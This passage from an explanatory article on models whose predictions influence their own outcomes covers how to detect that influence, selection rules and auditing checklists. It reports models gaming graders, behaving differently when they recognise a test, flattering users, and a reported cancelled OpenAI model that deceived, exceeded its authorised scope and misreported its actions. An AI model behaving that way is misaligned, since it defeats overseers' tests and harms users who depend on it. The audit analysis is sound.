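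Influence can be strong even when the gap is small. A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so even a strong effect on that event wouldn't change the score. The team should also compare how often the event happened in shown and withheld cases, separately for high and low forecasts, because a model could help campaigns with high forecasts and hurt those with low ones without changing the overall success rate.

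These methods don't work for engagement, because a team that withholds a chatbot's answers can't learn whether those answers would have brought the user back. The team has to judge the chatbot's behaviour directly or measure a different outcome.

### Why weak influence needs so many cases

B was easy to catch because it raised each campaign's chance by 30 percentage points. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect. For events with a 60% chance, the usual formula gives these sample sizes for an 80% chance of detecting the influence:

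| Rise in the event's chance when people see the forecast | Cases needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | about 30 |
| 10 points | about 350 |
| 3 points | about 4,100 |
| 1 point | about 37,000 |
| 0.3 points | about 420,000 |

The model that gains most from weak influence can be even harder to detect. When a forecast shifts an event's chance by a tenth of its deviation, the exaggeration that scores best moves that chance by only an eighth of a percentage point, and detecting this would take about 2.4 million cases of each kind. A team that finds no gap should therefore report the smallest effect it could have detected.

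### Adding noise to a live predictor

Switching a predictor off for some cases is often impractical. In a large system, other programs may depend on its output, and it may be unclear what they should do without it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposed leaving the predictor on and adding a small random amount to each prediction.

Their example is a search engine that predicts whether a page is news. The model has learned that news pages get many clicks, so when the search engine features the pages it rates highly, they get more clicks and their next ratings rise. A page's ratings today and tomorrow would be strongly correlated even without this loop, because a news page usually remains one. But the random noise added to the ratings is unrelated to anything else, so if pages whose ratings it raised today get higher ratings tomorrow, the published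 ratings must have caused the difference.

The simplest version of the method fits a straight line that relates tomorrow's rating to today's noise. A slope of 0.1 means that a tenth of any change in today's rating reappears in tomorrow's. The standard error of the slope is

s / (σ√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the natural variation in tomorrow's ratings, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of cases. If the noise is a tenth as large as the natural variation, 100,000 cases give a standard error of about 0.03, so a slope of 0.1 would be just detectable. Halving the noise quadruples the number of cases needed. The researchers reduce s by first predicting tomorrow's rating from today's, which makes the effect easier to detect. A more general version fits a curve instead of a straight line, because feedback may jump at a threshold, such as the point where the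 search engine starts to feature a page.

The researchers tried the general version of the method on a search engine's classifier that was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They used about 100,000 past cases, half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback. To create the feedback, they invented about six rules that raised a feature of a case if its previous prediction had been high. The noise was only enough to move a 50% prediction to about 52.5%. The method imperfectly recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the invented rules broke one of its assumptions. This is good evidence that the statistics work at a realistic scale, but it doesn't show that the live system had any feedback.

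The method measures the effect on later predictions, but an auditor could relate the noise to outcomes instead. In the crowdfunding example, the slope would then be the share of a forecast's deviation that comes true. With noise of 5 percentage points, the auditor would need about 75,000 campaigns for an 80% chance of detecting a share of 10%. Detecting the model that exploits this influence would take millions, because the model moves forecasts less than the noise does. This test measures how strongly events respond to forecasts, but it doesn't identify which candidate exploits that response.

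### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl developed a cruder test, outcome performativity A/B detection, that a team can run before it has trained a model. The team assigns each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin toss, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the outcome was more common after one prediction than the other. Comparing outcomes after a real model's predictions would not show whether the predictions influenced them, because a reasonably accurate model predicts "yes" for cases where the outcome was already more likely.

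If the outcome happens with frequency a after one prediction and b after the other, their estimate of the minimum number of cases per group is

3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

With frequencies of 60% and 63%, the formula gives about 2,000 cases. With that many, the average result only just reaches significance, so the test detects the difference about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too weak to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". They found such regions when they added simulated influence to public datasets on loans, diabetes, Kickstarter campaigns and other subjects.

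They then tried the test on real behaviour, using records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the full data for men's clothing (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 cases and 9% of samples of 10,000. This was partly because clicks were very rare. When the researchers discarded most of the cases without a click, so that both outcomes were equally common, the test detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000 instead of 5%. A company with rare outcomes would still need to collect a huge number of cases to build such a balanced sample. The study shows how the test performs on weak effects, but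 it provides little evidence about how people react to predictions, because a position on a page is not a forecast.

The test compares averages, so it can miss influence that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others. A significant result shows that predictions change outcomes, but a null result doesn't rule this out. Gower-Winter and Krempl also did not address outcomes that take a long time to appear.

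### Ethical limits in medicine

Random predictions are hard to justify in a hospital, because a doctor who reads that a patient will probably die may withdraw treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if influence is too subtle to detect without many costly or unethical interventions, using a predictive model there may be inappropriate unless another method can detect the influence.

Withholding predictions is easier to defend because the patients still get the usual care, but it becomes harder to defend once there is good evidence that the model helps. A hospital that can't install a model on every ward at once could choose the order of the wards at random, so that the wards still waiting serve as the group without predictions. Small amounts of noise may also be acceptable, since they change treatment only for patients close to the threshold, where the decision was already doubtful.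 However, the hospital can then measure the model's effect only on those patients.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose that part of the population receive care not guided by a risk score, so that developers can use those people's records to update the score. A larger group gives a better score but denies more people its benefits, so the researchers studied how large the group should be. They proved that with a well-chosen group, total costs need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N, and they argue that no alternative generally does better. A population 1,000 times as large would then have 100 times the total cost, or a tenth of the cost per person. A large health service can therefore withhold scores at a lower cost per person than a single clinic can. The researchers also showed how to choose the group's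 size for a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

### Choosing by a different rule

To remove the reward for influence after detecting it, the team has to change how it selects models. Each way of doing so involves a tradeoff. In the table, "incumbent" means the model already in service.

| Rule | Influence it stops rewarding | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
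| Choose on withheld predictions | Any effect of a prediction on its own outcome | Some people get no prediction, even if it would have helped them | Staff see the predictions anyway, or effects spread from shown cases to withheld ones |
| Run candidates unseen beside the incumbent | Any effect of the candidates' own predictions | The team learns nothing about how people respond to a candidate | The incumbent's influence favours candidates that agree with it |
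| Score all candidates on the same outcomes | Differences in persuasiveness, and weak pushes | The rule suits forecasts, not engagement | A persuasive candidate with a large audience can still win |
| Make fewer live comparisons | Part of every kind of influence | The product improves more slowly | A single comparison can release a harmful trait that training has made common |
| Let behavioural tests veto a winner | Influence through any behaviour that the tests catch | Testing takes time, and some good candidates never launch | The tests miss the behaviour, or developers retry until a candidate passes |

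Shadow testing, which runs a candidate without showing users its predictions, is cheap and safe because users see only the incumbent's predictions. It works well if the incumbent has no influence. If A is in service and B runs unseen, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.33, so B correctly loses. But if B is already in service, it raises each campaign's chance to 90%, and A scores 0.18 against B's 0.09. A new model that copies B's forecasts would also score 0.09. Shadow testing therefore stops new models from winning through influence, but it can keep an old model in service that already won that way. Withholding avoids this because nobody sees the incumbent's prediction either.

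A team can score all candidates on the same outcomes even when each case is separate. In the crowdfunding test, the team could show backers one model's forecast, chosen at random for each campaign, but score both models on every campaign. Both would then average 0.21, and B would lose its large advantage. Rotating users between candidates has a similar purpose, but it failed in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation.

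The crudest remedy is to limit the number of live comparisons. In the worked case from animal breeding, cutting twelve rounds to four reduces the added influence from 2.96 to 0.99 standard deviations, but also gives up two-thirds of the improvement in the metric. If the team uses the freed users to make each remaining arm three times as large, the comparisons become more accurate, and the four rounds add 1.21 standard deviations of influence instead of 0.99. Still, this may be the only remedy available to a small company that can't run withheld cases or build good behavioural tests.

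Only the last two rules in the table apply to a chatbot chosen by how often users return, and only a veto can tell flattery from real help.

### What repeated vetoes select for

A veto works best when developers use it once per candidate. If 10% of candidates are manipulative and a test catches 80% of those without rejecting any others, about 2% of the candidates that pass are manipulative. The veto is much weaker if developers revise a model that fails and test it again. If each revision leaves the manipulation in place but has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten revisions passes.

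Revisions often remove the fault, but a pass looks the same whether the developers fixed the behaviour or only changed how the model behaves on the test. A team can reduce the risk of being misled by keeping some tests that it never uses to guide revisions, writing new ones after training, and counting failed attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy both to reward the model in training and to evaluate it. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The A/B results are encouraging because real users' messages were not part of the fixed test. But if a similar automated grader produced all of these scores, a model that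 had learned which kinds of sycophancy the grader misses would do well on every one.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. This can weaken a rule that lets a test block a launch, because the rule depends on how well the test predicts what happens afterwards. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because of findings about the model's awareness of being evaluated.

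### How OpenAI applied its new launch rules

In its review of the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to hold a model back, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.

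The evidence since then is mixed. The sycophancy results for GPT-5 suggest that OpenAI started to measure the trait it had missed. But its promises were about launches, and OpenAI still brought back GPT-4o three months later. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, February 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it.

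The August 2026 update to ChatGPT is a closer test of the rule, because an offline test and live results disagreed. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, reports on long simulated conversations in which a difficult user tries to draw out harmful replies. On self-harm, 9.9% of the new Sol model's replies broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous version from June, and OpenAI called the difference statistically significant. It launched the model anyway, because its live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results disagreed.

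This looks like the decision that OpenAI had promised not to repeat, but the live evidence was different. In April 2025 it showed that users liked the model, whereas in August 2026 it was a direct count of harmful replies in real use, which is arguably a better guide than conversations designed to be difficult. The new model also did better on the self-harm test than the versions before June, one of which had scored 85.2% in May. Live evidence is weaker for serious failures because they are rare. If harmful replies about self-harm occurred once in 100,000 conversations, a test arm with that many conversations would contain one on average, or three if the rate tripled, and chance could easily hide the difference.

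The system card also covers hallucination and emotional reliance, but its table of contents has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing the result, but an outside auditor can't tell from the card whether OpenAI ran the sycophancy check for this launch that was missing in April 2025.

The clearest veto came a month later, on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations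 of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and accurately reported its own actions. The veto meant giving up a model that people had expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI also extended vetoes to an earlier stage. When it launched GPT-6 Astra that September, it described an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This limits what a model can do before any A/B test begins.

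The cancellation shows that OpenAI will give up a more capable model because of its behaviour. But most users would object to deception about completed work if they noticed it. Flattery is harder to veto because users like it. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI rejecting a model that users clearly preferred, as they did HH, because the behaviour they liked was bad for them.

### When the influence is the purpose

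Some predictions, such as dropout warnings and sepsis alarms, exist to change outcomes. Withheld cases can show whether these predictions are accurate, but not whether using them helps anyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that some medical guidelines and reviews still treat good predictive performance as enough to justify using a model.

Alternatively, the hospital can choose by outcomes in a randomised trial, assigning patients or wards to one model, another model or the usual care and comparing deaths, complications and side effects. On the ward described earlier, effective warnings reduced the AUC to 0.50 but also cut the overall complication rate from 20% to 10%. A trial with about 200 patients per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The radiotherapy model would fail such a trial because survival fell from 45% to 35%, and a trial with about 370 patients per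 arm would probably detect that drop.

Doctors who treat patients in both arms of a trial may apply what they learn from the model to all of them, and this interference can hide the benefit of a good model. Assigning whole wards or hospitals to each arm reduces the interference but usually requires many more patients. A trial also tests the model together with the way staff respond to it, so the result may not hold in a hospital where staff respond differently.

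A company can use the same approach to test a chatbot without relying on engagement. The maker of a study assistant could compare how well students do in an exam taken without it, and the maker of a tax assistant could compare errors in the returns its users file. A candidate could still win by influencing its users, but only if the influence led to better exam results or fewer errors. These outcomes are slower and more expensive to collect than return rates, and they cover only part of what a general chatbot does. The company could measure them for a random sample of users and reject any candidate that wins on return rates but does worse on these outcomes.

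### A checklist for an auditor

1. Ask who or what can act on the model's output before the outcome occurs. If the answer is nobody and nothing, accuracy is a safe metric.
2. Get the results for every arm and every round, including the losing candidates and the number of users in each.
3. Find out which model was in service when the team collected each dataset, and who saw its predictions.
4. Compare each candidate's score, and the rate of the outcome, on shown and withheld cases. Record the smallest effect that the comparison could have detected.
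5. If the influence is intended, ask for the results of a trial that compared outcomes for the people affected.
6. For a model chosen by engagement, check which behaviours the team tested for and whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.
7. Count how often developers revised and retested the winner, and test it on something they have never seen.
8. Look for a launch that the team cancelled despite a good live result. If there has never been one, find out what happened the last time a tester objected.
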